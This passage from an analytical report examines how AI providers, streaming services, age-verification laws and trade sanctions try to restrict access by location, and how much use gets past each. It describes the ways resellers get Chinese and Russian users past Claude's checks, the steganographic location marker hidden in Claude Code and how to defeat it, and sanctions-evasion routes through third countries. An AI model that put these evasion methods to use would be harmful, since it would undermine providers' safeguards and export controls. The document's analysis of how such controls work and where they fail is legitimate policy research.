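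Public information about company ownership varies by country. Britain's free register lists the people who own more than a quarter of a company, though it relies largely on what companies declare. Singapore sells extracts that list direct shareholders but keeps its register of ultimate controllers closed to the public. Singapore is important because the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder, has reported a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries there used to get round controls and acquire American technology.

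Even a complete list of shareholders can mislead, because one person may hold shares on behalf of another, a contract can give control without any shares, and owners may change after the check. Anthropic's 2025 rule addresses some of this by covering companies whose ownership structure subjects them to control from an excluded jurisdiction, with the 50% threshold as one case. But control is harder to prove than a percentage, so a reviewer can more easily block or clear a company by mistake.

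Research of this kind takes hours or days, which is reasonable for a million-dollar contract but not for a firm that signs up with a credit card and spends $50 a month. Large customers may also buy access through a cloud company rather than from the model's developer. Anthropic's November 2026 rules cover that route too, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). But the cloud company's staff know the customer best, and they want to make sales. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* cites unnamed insiders who said that salespeople for foreign cloud companies in China had asked contacts in Africa and the Americas to open overseas accounts for their customers.

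### Language and working hours

The way people use an account is harder to fake than a phone number, because they would have to keep up the pretence every day. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* describes a user in China who at first dared to write to Claude only in English, but later relaxed and switched to Chinese. Anthropic closed his account after more than a year, but the reason it gave was that its system had flagged him as under 18.

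Language is weak evidence of location. Millions of people in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan write in Chinese, as do emigrants elsewhere, and Russian is an everyday language in Kazakhstan and parts of Israel. If a provider banned people for using either language, most of those it banned outside China and Russia would be entitled to use the service.

Working hours can distinguish Beijing from San Francisco but not from Singapore, which is in the same time zone but has different public holidays. In September 2026 Leiphone reported that Anthropic had identified and closed some Singapore accounts because of a Chinese make-up workday. China's government often moves working days to weekends in exchange for longer holidays, and Sunday 20 September was one such workday. An office that was normally quiet on Sundays but busy on that one would have stood out from other offices in Singapore.

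The reasoning is sound, but the report is poorly supported. Leiphone again relied on unnamed insiders and didn't explain how those insiders knew that the calendar was the reason. A single busy Sunday could also result from an urgent deadline, or from a Singaporean firm having customers in China. Activity on several Chinese make-up workdays in a row, and none on Chinese holidays that Singapore doesn't observe, would be much stronger evidence of where the staff work, though it still wouldn't show who owns the company.

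### The hidden check in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried to learn about the customers behind relay services. Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, so it can examine that computer and send the result with the customer's requests.

Claude Code sends requests straight to Anthropic by default, but users can enter a different server address. A reseller's customers do this to route their requests through the reseller. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) reproduces code from a version released in late June. If the user had set an unofficial address, this code checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, compared the address with a list of domains, and searched the address for 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI laboratories, such as "deepseek".

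The domain list had 147 entries. They included Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and many resellers of Claude access, according to *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026). One entry was "cn", which matched every address ending in China's national suffix.

Claude Code then hid the result in the sentence it adds to each request to tell the model the date. If the time zone was Chinese, it changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. If the address matched the domain list, a keyword or both, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three nearly identical characters, depending on which matched. The two date formats and four possible apostrophes allowed the sentence to carry eight different messages without a reader noticing. Hiding information in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

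A reseller could easily have removed a separate field labelled "time zone" before passing the request on, but it had no reason to change the sentence about the date, where the information was hidden. Huxiu's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026), whose writer decoded the list of 147 domains on his own computer, makes much the same point. He also says the time-zone check was how Anthropic caught VPN users, since few of them change their computer's clock. The published code doesn't support this for VPN users who connected to Anthropic directly, because the check ran only when the user had set an unofficial address.

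According to The Decoder, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 was the first to expose the feature and traced it to a version released on 2 April. News of it spread on 30 June and 1 July. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one. The next release, on 2 July, was due to remove it. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account.

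Critics objected more to the concealment than to the information, which was slight. Anthropic had disguised the lists in the program so that a simple search wouldn't find them, and had left the feature out of the release notes. Claude Code can read a developer's files and run commands on the computer, so its users depend on Anthropic to be open about what else it does. Thereallo accepted the aim of detecting resellers but argued that Anthropic could have used a documented data field and announced it.

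Resellers could have stripped out the field within days if Anthropic had documented it, but it stayed secret for only about three months anyway. Thereallo pointed out that a serious adversary could defeat the check by changing the address or the time zone. In his view it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate arrangements, such as an employer's internal gateway. For example, a Chinese engineer in Berlin who worked through such a gateway and still had her laptop set to Chinese time would have had the time-zone mark on every request. Anthropic hasn't published how many requests carried a mark or what it did about them, so nobody outside the company can tell how accurate the check was.

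The discovery led Alibaba to forbid its employees to use Claude Code at work, and an internal memo cited "back-door risks". The ban may have suited Anthropic, which had accused Alibaba in June of large-scale distillation. A large company has more to fear from being identified than a lone programmer does. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a source who told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if it were caught breaking Anthropic's terms.

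### When most of the flagged users are allowed

As with residential proxies, even an accurate test is risky to act on alone because barred users are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1% of them in barred places, and a test catches 90% of the barred users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900,000 of the one million barred users and 990,000 of the 99 million allowed ones. The test classifies about 99% of all users correctly, but if the provider bans everyone it flags, 52% of those banned will be allowed users.

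The odds give the same result. Before the test, there are 99 allowed users for every barred one. The test flags 90% of barred users and 1% of allowed users, so a barred user is 90 times as likely to be flagged. Flagged users therefore include 99 allowed users for every 90 barred ones.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, meaning that a mistake by one test doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first, and the provider can choose to ban only users flagged by both tests or all users flagged by at least one.

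| Who gets banned | Barred users banned | Allowed users banned | Share of bans that are false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the single test flags | 900,000 | 990,000 | 52% |
| Only people both tests flag | 810,000 | 9,900 | 1.2% |
| Anyone either test flags | 990,000 | 1,970,100 | 67% |

Requiring both flags cuts false blocks by a factor of 100 but raises the number of barred users who get through from 100,000 to 190,000. That is an excellent trade-off for a company that only has to take reasonable precautions, but it may not be for one that wants to keep out a particular laboratory.

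A provider can also run the second test only on people who fail the first. This suits identity checks, which are too burdensome to impose on everybody. The arithmetic is the same as for requiring both flags, except that 990,000 allowed users now have to submit a passport and a face scan, and nearly all of them are then cleared. If the restriction is based on location, an identity check that tests nationality will wrongly clear the Canadian in Shanghai and wrongly fail the Russian in New Zealand.

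In practice the errors are rarely independent. The Chinese engineer in Berlin may have a Shanghai time zone, a Chinese bank card and a Chinese passport, and may write to the chatbot in Chinese, all because she grew up in China. Suppose the second test also flags 30%, rather than 1%, of the allowed users whom the first test wrongly flags. Blocking only users flagged by both tests would then produce 297,000 false blocks instead of 9,900, mostly of emigrants from the excluded countries.

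A reseller can supply a barred user with an account, a foreign phone number, a foreign card and a household internet address that all agree with one another. To the provider these look like three separate confirmations, but the customer bought them together. Suppose the first test misses 100,000 barred users, all of them customers of such resellers, and the second test checks another item in the same package. A provider that bans anyone flagged by either test would expect to miss only 10,000 of them if it assumed the tests were independent. It still misses all 100,000, and adding the second test doubles its false blocks.

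A second signal is therefore most useful when the reseller would need separate effort to fake it, or can't fake it at all. For example, a reseller can buy another phone number in minutes but has little control over which Sundays its customers work.

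## How many people get past streaming geoblocks and website blocks

Streaming services, adult websites and governments began blocking users by location long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured how people responded to several of these blocks. In some cases, between half and nearly all of the blocked use continued. But some of China's older blocks keep out the great majority of its internet users, even though a VPN gets past them.

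### Streaming catalogues

A streaming service offers different films in different countries because it buys the rights country by country. Copyright is national, so a studio can license the same film to Netflix in Canada and to a broadcaster in Germany, and buyers pay more for exclusive rights. Netflix then has to stop customers in Germany from watching the film, which it does mainly by inferring their country from their IP address.

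EU law mostly allows streaming services to geoblock. The 2018 regulation that stops online shops from turning away customers from other member states doesn't cover films and television. A separate regulation lets subscribers to paid services keep their home catalogue while they travel within the EU. The service has to verify where the subscriber lives, using at most two kinds of evidence from a list that includes identity documents, payment details and broadband contracts. An IP address is not enough on its own.

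Until 2016, Netflix did little about customers who used a VPN to watch another country's catalogue. Many Australians subscribed to the American service this way before Netflix opened in Australia in 2015. In January 2016 the company launched in 130 more countries, and about a week later it announced that it would block VPNs and similar relays. VPN companies switched to new IP addresses, Netflix blocked those too, and this has continued since. When Netflix extended its blocking to some residential IP addresses in 2021, subscribers who had no VPN complained that titles had disappeared.

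Customers on a detected VPN may now see only the titles for which Netflix holds worldwide rights. This makes a false block less harmful, because somebody who uses a VPN for privacy loses part of the catalogue instead of the whole service. An AI company could similarly disable a single feature for users on a detected VPN, but this approach would not work for a model that it withholds from a country altogether.

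It is unclear how much viewing gets past the block. Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, told investors in April 2016 that the customers who objected were a small but vocal minority and that the effect on the business was inconsequential. Few subscribers therefore seem to have cancelled over the block, but those who stayed may have given up on foreign catalogues or found a VPN that still worked.

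Surveys of VPN ownership don't show how many people get past geoblocks, because many people have a VPN for work or for privacy on public Wi-Fi. Suppose 30% of a country's streaming subscribers have a VPN, a third of those use it to reach foreign catalogues, and they do so for a tenth of their viewing. Then only 10% of subscribers evade the geoblock, and only about 1% of all viewing gets past it. That 1% isn't the leakage rate, because it leaves out the foreign viewing that the block prevented.

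### The legal test of an adequate geoblock

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026) whether a geoblock that a VPN can bypass is enough to meet a company's legal duty in one kind of copyright dispute.

Copyright in some of Anne Frank's writings lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation and two scholarly bodies put a free edition of her manuscripts online. The site blocked visitors from the Netherlands, and visitors from countries where the copyright had expired had to declare that they were in one before entering. The Anne Frank Fund, a separate organisation that holds the copyright, sued. It lost twice in interim proceedings because the Dutch courts thought the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. It then appealed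 to the Dutch Supreme Court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled that a publisher in this position does not infringe the Dutch copyright if its geoblock is "effective", and that a state-of-the-art geoblock can be effective even though users can bypass it with a VPN. If a geoblock had to be impossible to bypass, a copyright surviving in one country could in practice prevent readers in all the others from getting a free edition.

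Whether a block is effective depends on proportionality. A court has to consider whether the measure suits its purpose, how users can circumvent it, what the alternatives would cost, and whether any of them would protect the copyright about as well while interfering less with people who are entitled to read the work. The CJEU thought that requiring a password or subscription would probably go too far, because it would deprive readers in other countries of free access. The declaration button did not count as effective because it relied entirely on the visitor's honesty. If the geoblock proved inadequate, the publisher would be liable for the infringement, not the VPN company.

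The Dutch Supreme Court still has to decide whether this geoblock is "state of the art", a term the CJEU did not define. It could mean only an up-to-date geolocation database, or also VPN detection of the kind Netflix uses. Many websites don't use such detection. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes a test of 154 adult websites with two commercial VPNs, in which only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs.

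The Dutch judges had also asked whether it matters how willing and able the public is to use a VPN. The CJEU did not set an acceptable level of circumvention, and said only that the possibility of circumvention is not decisive in itself. A geoblock can therefore be legally adequate even if many people get past it. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), the decision binds other national courts that face a similar issue. But the reasoning depends on readers elsewhere having a right to free access, and a court might strike a different balance for an export control or a ban on a dangerous feature.

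### Adult websites in the United States and Britain

Some of the best measurements of geoblock circumvention come from American adult websites. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking all visitors from most of those states by IP address. Two large competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

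In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied the browsing records of about 550,000 US internet users from 2022 to 2024. Software on the users' own devices collected the records, and the researchers knew each device's home area independently of its IP address, so visits made through a VPN still appeared under the right state. They compared changes in browsing after Pornhub blocked a state with changes over the same weeks in states where it remained available.

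In the second month after the block, people spent 54% less time on Pornhub than they otherwise would have. The remaining 46% was probably mostly VPN use, which the researchers couldn't observe directly, but some of it may have been people looking at the page that announced the block.

Brown and colleagues also give a higher figure, 59%, for the share of earlier time that persisted across all the large sites that restricted access. Another 21% moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 21% disappeared (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). But some of the restricted sites admitted adults who completed an age check, and the calculation counts those legal visits as circumvention. Pornhub accounted for only about three-fifths of the time on the restricted sites (1.40 of 2.39 minutes a week), although the researchers consider the problem unimportant on the grounds that its share was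 the vast majority. The other restricted sites kept roughly 78% of their earlier time, and some of that may have been legal. The 46% for Pornhub is therefore the better estimate of how much use gets past a geoblock.

Leakage looks much worse if the aim was to reduce pornography use overall. Sites that ignored the laws already accounted for about half the time spent on the top 25 sites, so total time on those 25 sites fell by only about 10%.

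The panel contained no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. It also missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, whereas most visits to Pornhub come from phones. The 46% figure is a share of time, not of people. Among devices that visited any adult site, the heaviest-using third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest-using third about eight seconds, so a fairly small group could account for most of the remaining time.

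Google searches show a similar pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that passed age-verification laws with an estimate of what would have happened without them, based on a weighted combination of states that had no such laws (a synthetic control). Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for its main non-complying competitor were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. A 2025 version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, put the increase in VPN searches at 34.2%, so the size of that effect is rather uncertain.

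VPN searches are a poor measure of VPN use because someone may search once and then use the same VPN for years. Google also assigns searches to states by IP address, so searches made through a VPN may not count toward the user's state. The Phoenix Center (2025) found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks after the state laws, while *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a jump that faded within days during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Searches may fade because people lose interest or because everyone who wanted a VPN already has one.

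Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography on 25 July 2025, and visitors could avoid many of them by connecting through a VPN server abroad. Ofcom, the British regulator, estimates that daily VPN users rose from roughly 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. About a third of the initial increase lasted into November. These figures cover VPN use for every purpose, so they don't show how many people were avoiding age checks or how many of those people were under 18.

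### China's firewall

China's government blocks many foreign websites on the mainland through a system known as the Great Firewall. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, it suddenly blocked Instagram too. In a sample of posts that users had tagged with a mainland location, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it. That was about 53% of the earlier number, even though posting now required a VPN or something similar. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings in a day.

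The people who stayed on Instagram had been getting more likes and comments than those who left, so evasion was most common among users who had the most to lose by leaving. Once they had a VPN, many also joined Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009. Getting a VPN for one service makes every other blocked service easier to reach, which suggests that more people will get past a new geoblock in a country where many already have a VPN.

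These numbers cover only the small minority of users who tag their location, and only about the first month. Casual users who looked at photos without posting any may have given up more easily.

Twitter's older block held up much better. By a rough estimate from tagged posts shortly before the Instagram block, 0.026% of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available. If mainlanders would otherwise have tweeted as much as people in Hong Kong, leakage was only about 1.5%. Hong Kong is richer and more international, so the comparison is imperfect, but even if mainland demand had been only a tenth as strong, leakage would have been about 15%. Mainland users also had Weibo, a similar Chinese service that most of their friends probably used.

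Using a VPN takes time and money, but giving people free access isn't always enough to change what they read. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment from 2015 to 2017 that gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the firewall for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who were offered free access never used it, and access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. The experiment included about 1,800 students, although a Stanford University summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, counts 1,400, perhaps because it leaves out those who already had such tools.

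Some of the students were also encouraged for four months to visit Western news sites. They read more of this news, even after the encouragement ended, and this changed their knowledge and political attitudes. This suggests that the students were initially uninterested partly because they didn't know what the sites offered. A crisis can also create demand, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*.

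The experiment measured students' interest in political news when few of them were looking for it. Its results apply much less to a tool that somebody needs for work, because a programmer who already knows what a blocked AI model can do doesn't need four months of encouragement to try it.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's age limit for social media is a case where demand is strong and evasion takes almost no effort. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The platforms have to identify both age and country, and most failures seem to come from the age checks.

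Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. This early figure counts accounts, so it doesn't show how many children lost access.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), from the regulator eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the limit and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The rule doesn't cover some of that use, because children can, for example, watch YouTube without an account.

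Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over. VPN use was less common, probably because most children didn't need one.

For *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of those aged 14 and 15, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 73% of those who would have used them still did. The estimate is 65% if the comparison is instead with Americans aged 14 and 15, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms. Three-quarters of the teenagers covered by the age limit considered it easy to get round. The methods they reported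 included lying when a platform asked their age (57%), using a parent's or older sibling's account (42%) and using a VPN (30%).

A revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026) reports that the share of 14- and 15-year-olds obeying the limit fell from about 25% to about 5% within two months. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* gives the later figure as 6%, from a survey of 792 teenagers, 423 of whom had also been surveyed in April.

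Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the fall to peer pressure. The teenagers said that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop using the platforms before they would stop themselves, and they thought of those who obeyed as less popular. With only a quarter obeying, many of that quarter had good reason to return. The explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't rule out others, such as teenagers learning easier workarounds. (Bursztyn runs a company that sells digital wellness tools and Duckworth advises it, though the company had no role in the research.)

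### What predicts evasion

The table compares the share of use that continued under each block with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

| Block | What the figure measures | Share that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter in mainland China, five years after the block | People tweeting each day, compared with Hong Kong | About 1.5% |
| Pornhub in US states, second month | Adults' time on the site | 46% |
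| Instagram in mainland China, first month | People posting each day | 53% |
| Social media for Australians aged 14 and 15, fourth month | Teenagers who used a restricted platform in the past week | 73% |
| Social media for Australians aged 14 and 15, sixth month | Teenagers not obeying the limit | About 95% |

These cases differ in too many ways to show exactly how much each cause matters. Demand probably matters most, since people who don't want what is blocked won't use even a free VPN, as with many of the students in Beijing. Strong demand often comes from what users have already built on a service, such as an Instagram audience or a circle of school friends.

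Good substitutes reduce circumvention, but they can also defeat the purpose of the restriction. Americans shifted about a fifth of the time they had spent on restricted adult sites to sites that ignored the law, where they no longer needed to evade a block. Weibo, as a substitute for Twitter, served China's government better because the government could censor it.

A sudden block on a popular product cuts off many people who already know its value, whereas most of the mainlanders who came online after 2009 had never used Twitter. If this explains much of the difference between Twitter and Instagram, an AI company that never launches in a country should see less leakage than one that withdraws after people have come to rely on its product. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Instagram figure covers the first month and some of those users may have left later.

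The effort of getting around a block matters when people want the product but not very badly. Australian teenagers often had to do nothing, whereas a Pornhub user had to find a VPN and sometimes pay for it. Most of that effort comes at the start. Someone who already has a working VPN has little reason to give up, which may be why time spent on Pornhub fell in the first week and then stayed roughly level.

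### Whether the evidence applies to AI

Most of these people wanted entertainment or companionship. Programmers, businesses and governments want AI for other reasons, so the percentages may not apply to them.

Professionals may be more likely to evade restrictions because they have more money and more to gain, but they can also have more to lose. A programmer who saves several hours a week with a blocked model can justify paying far more for access than somebody who wants to watch a film. However, none of the restrictions measured here carried much risk for users, while a company caught breaking a provider's terms could lose its account in the middle of a project or face legal trouble. Alibaba's ban on using Claude Code at work shows that a large company may stop using a blocked product once it fears detection.

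Professionals may also need less effort than consumers, because they can pay a relay service to deceive the AI company for them. How hard that is affects them mainly through the service's price and reliability.

A government laboratory needs only one dependable route past a block and can assign staff to find one. The consumer studies can't show whether the laboratory would succeed.

These studies are much more informative about people who use a chatbot for homework, letters or curiosity. Such users resemble the people studied, and many can switch to a domestic chatbot as easily as Pornhub's users switched to a competitor. They also face stricter checks, since Claude requires a phone number from a supported country as well as an acceptable connection. If demand were equal, leakage among them should be below Pornhub's 46%, unless resellers make phone numbers as easy to get as VPNs.

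## How goods and payments get round sanctions

Unlike most streaming blocks and age limits, trade sanctions restrict organizations that have money, staff and a pressing need for the goods. The best-documented case is Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues calculated in *Trade Sanctions* (2025) that by July 2024 Western countries had banned the export to Russia of goods that made up more than 36% of its pre-war imports by value.

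### The route of a diverted shipment

Suppose a German company makes an electronic component that it is banned from selling to Russia. It sells a batch to its usual distributor, which sells it to a trading company in Kazakhstan, and the export papers name Kazakhstan as the destination. The trading company then sells the batch to a Russian importer that supplies an arms factory. Chains are often longer. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026), a presentation from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) Institute, describes a typical chain as having a distributor, two intermediaries and a final seller between the producer and the Russian buyer. Each company deals only with its neighbours in the chain, so the producer may not know where its component ended up.

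Some supply chains depend on false documents. An Estonian court convicted a company that had exported gas generators and propulsion systems to Russian military customers, using certificates that named Turkey as the place of use. An Estonian freight forwarder was fined €100,000 for helping to move testing machines to Russia through Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The simplest method is to unload the goods in Russia before they reach the third country, since lorries from the EU to Central Asia often cross Russia. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes how a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders the goods and a Russian customer takes ownership when the lorry unloads in Russia.

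### Inferring diversion from trade records

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov looked for this trade in *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023), which they later expanded into *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). They concentrated on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, whose customs union with Russia lets goods enter Russia with few checks.

A jump in European exports to these countries could reflect growth in their own demand rather than diversion. The researchers therefore compared sanctioned with unsanctioned goods, before and after the sanctions, and checked both against exports to the rest of the world. Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise by 80% and exports of unsanctioned goods by 40%, while both rise by 10% elsewhere. General growth in Armenian demand could explain the 40%, leaving an excess of about 29% (1.8 / 1.4 ≈ 1.29).

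The real excess was between 20% and 45%, depending on the type of goods. It appeared in April 2022, the second month of the sanctions, and grew until the end of the summer. Before the war, the two groups had followed similar trends. The method may understate diversion, because many Western companies left Russia voluntarily and intermediaries probably rerouted some of their unsanctioned products too.

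Chupilkin and colleagues looked for goods that never arrived by comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade. If Germany records €100 million of exports to Kyrgyzstan, Kyrgyzstan should record about the same amount of imports from Germany, or slightly more, because import values include freight and insurance. For one category of engine parts, the importing side recorded 95% of the exported value in 2021 but only 17% in 2022. Across all goods, more than $2 billion a year went missing between Europe and the three countries in 2022 and 2023, about half of the unusual growth in exports to them.

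Poor record-keeping could also produce such gaps, but it wouldn't explain why they opened suddenly in 2022 and were wider for sanctioned industrial and military-related goods. European trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union, showed no similar gap. In February 2023 the EU banned dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from transiting through Russia, and the gap for those goods then narrowed relative to the gaps for other goods.

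Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the export boom to the region was far too large to be serving local demand. In Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the additional trade was equivalent to 8 to 11% of annual GDP in 2022. But the rise in exports of sanctioned goods through the three countries replaced less than 10% of the direct European trade that Russia had lost.

Products varied widely around the average. The additional exports replaced over half of the lost trade in more than 450 product categories. They replaced more than 100% of the lost trade in laptops and about 45% in cars with large engines.

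### How much still reaches Russia

Many Western products never pass through Western countries. An American phone assembled in China used to reach Russia through a trading company in Ireland, but after the sanctions it could go through one in Hong Kong. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) identifies such sales using Russian customs records that list the trademark on each shipment.

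Russia's direct imports of sanctioned Western-branded industrial goods fell to about a ninth of their 2021 level by 2023. Traders in neutral countries replaced roughly a fifth of the lost trade, and products with non-Western trademarks replaced another 39% of it. If imports would otherwise have stayed at their 2021 level, Russia still received about 29% of the Western-branded goods it would have imported (11% directly and 18% through intermediaries). Counting the substitutes raises the figure to about 64%. The 29% is closer to a leakage rate, while the 64% is a better indication of what Russian industry could still do, provided the substitutes worked as well as the originals. Neither figure is exact, because some direct trade was legal and these records largely omit goods entering through the customs union.

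Egorov and colleagues used similar records but compared imports of sanctioned products with imports of unsanctioned ones. Imports of a product from countries that had banned it fell by 62%. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries rose by close to 150%, so total imports of sanctioned products fell by only 27%. Russian companies that had relied on the banned imports still lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

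But imports of the critical components that go directly into weapons did not fall. Weapons makers may have been willing to pay more than anyone else, or the state may have helped them find supplies.

The KSE Institute tracks 50 types of product, from microchips to machine tools, that Western governments consider most important to Russia's war effort. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) reported that the value of these imports had been down by more than half for an extended period and hadn't returned to its pre-war level. China's share had risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75–85%. Computer-controlled machine tools were the only group that Russia imported more of than before.

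Western companies' products still arrive, although direct sales from Western countries have almost disappeared. Shkurenko estimates that 16% of these imports are made in sanctioning countries and shipped through others, and that a further 13% are made by Western companies' operations elsewhere. In 2023 the shares were 21% and 18%. Most of the rest comes from producers outside the sanctioning countries. Egorov and colleagues, however, found that rerouted goods made up nearly all the growth in imports from friendly countries. The findings may differ partly because their study covers thousands of products, ends in 2023 and measures growth, whereas Shkurenko's percentages describe all imports of the 50 types.

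### What customs data miss

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, and the unofficial records available to researchers have been incomplete since 2023. The April 2026 edition of KSE's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) therefore relies on what Russia's trading partners report. The UAE, which supplied about 5% of Russia's imports of the 50 product types in 2023, publishes no figures by product. Kazakhstan's latest figures when that edition came out were from February 2024. Governments that fear American penalties also have a reason to hide sales to Russia.

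Diversion is harder to detect in exports to Hong Kong than in exports to Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan normally buys so little that researchers can see a suspicious jump, whereas Western countries sell Hong Kong so many chips for legitimate use that a diverted batch barely changes the total.

These gaps can change the result a great deal. An earlier KSE study used individual Russian customs records and found that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*. The two studies cover different periods, but Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their partner-reported data systematically undercount circumvention, and they name China and Hong Kong as two likely sources of the shortfall. The reported fall of more than half is therefore probably too large.

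### The price premium

Every intermediary takes a margin, and sellers in neutral countries know that their Russian customers have few alternatives. By 2025 Russia was paying a premium of about 300% on the 50 product types it bought from China, or four times what China's other customers paid. The premium doubled quickly in 2023, when Chinese sales rose sharply. But across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world market price was below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have declined recently.

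Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these results depend heavily on method, and they make no claim about cause. Customs categories are broad. If one category contains both $2 and $20 chips, and Russia buys mostly the $20 ones while other customers buy the $2 ones, the data show a large premium even if nobody overcharges Russia. Russia was also already paying China more than other customers did in 2021, before the sanctions, so the sanctions can't account for all of the 300%.

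*Decision to leave* partly avoids this problem by following the same type of product under the same trademark over time. Prices of Western-branded goods rose by about 25% relative to other goods of the same type. This is probably a better estimate of how much the sanctions added to the price of an ordinary Western product up to 2023, but it is less useful for the scarcest components or for prices since then.

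### Banks as a point of control

Goods can take many routes, but they still have to be paid for, and banks have more to lose from breaking sanctions than a newly registered trading company does. Exporters of some products usually require a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises payment and the seller's bank confirms it, and both banks have to check the customers. Chupilkin and colleagues found that exports of sanctioned products to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose much less when the products normally rely on such letters.

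The threat of losing access to the American financial system can also work quickly. In 2023 Russia typically bought $1–10 million a month of one group of sensitive electronics from India. By August 2024 this had grown to $137 million, making India the second-largest supplier after China. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association, warning banks about payments for such goods. In September the trade fell to $7 million. The timing suggests the warning worked, but this is a single case that may have had other causes, and the buyers may have found suppliers elsewhere.

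### Location checks in American sanctions cases

People can move money without a bank by using cryptocurrency, but many still depend on companies to exchange or process it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions, has penalized several of these companies, and some online brokers, for serving people in places such as Iran and Crimea. OFAC's enforcement releases describe in unusual detail how location checks fail.

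| Company | Year | Apparent violations | Settlement with OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitPay | 2021 | 2,102 | $507,375 |
| Kraken | 2022 | 826 | $362,159 |
| Binance | 2023 | 1,667,153 | $968,618,825 |
| Interactive Brokers | 2025 | 12,367 | $11,832,136 |
| Exodus | 2025 | 254 | $3,103,360 |
| TradeStation | 2026 | 481 | $1,110,661 |

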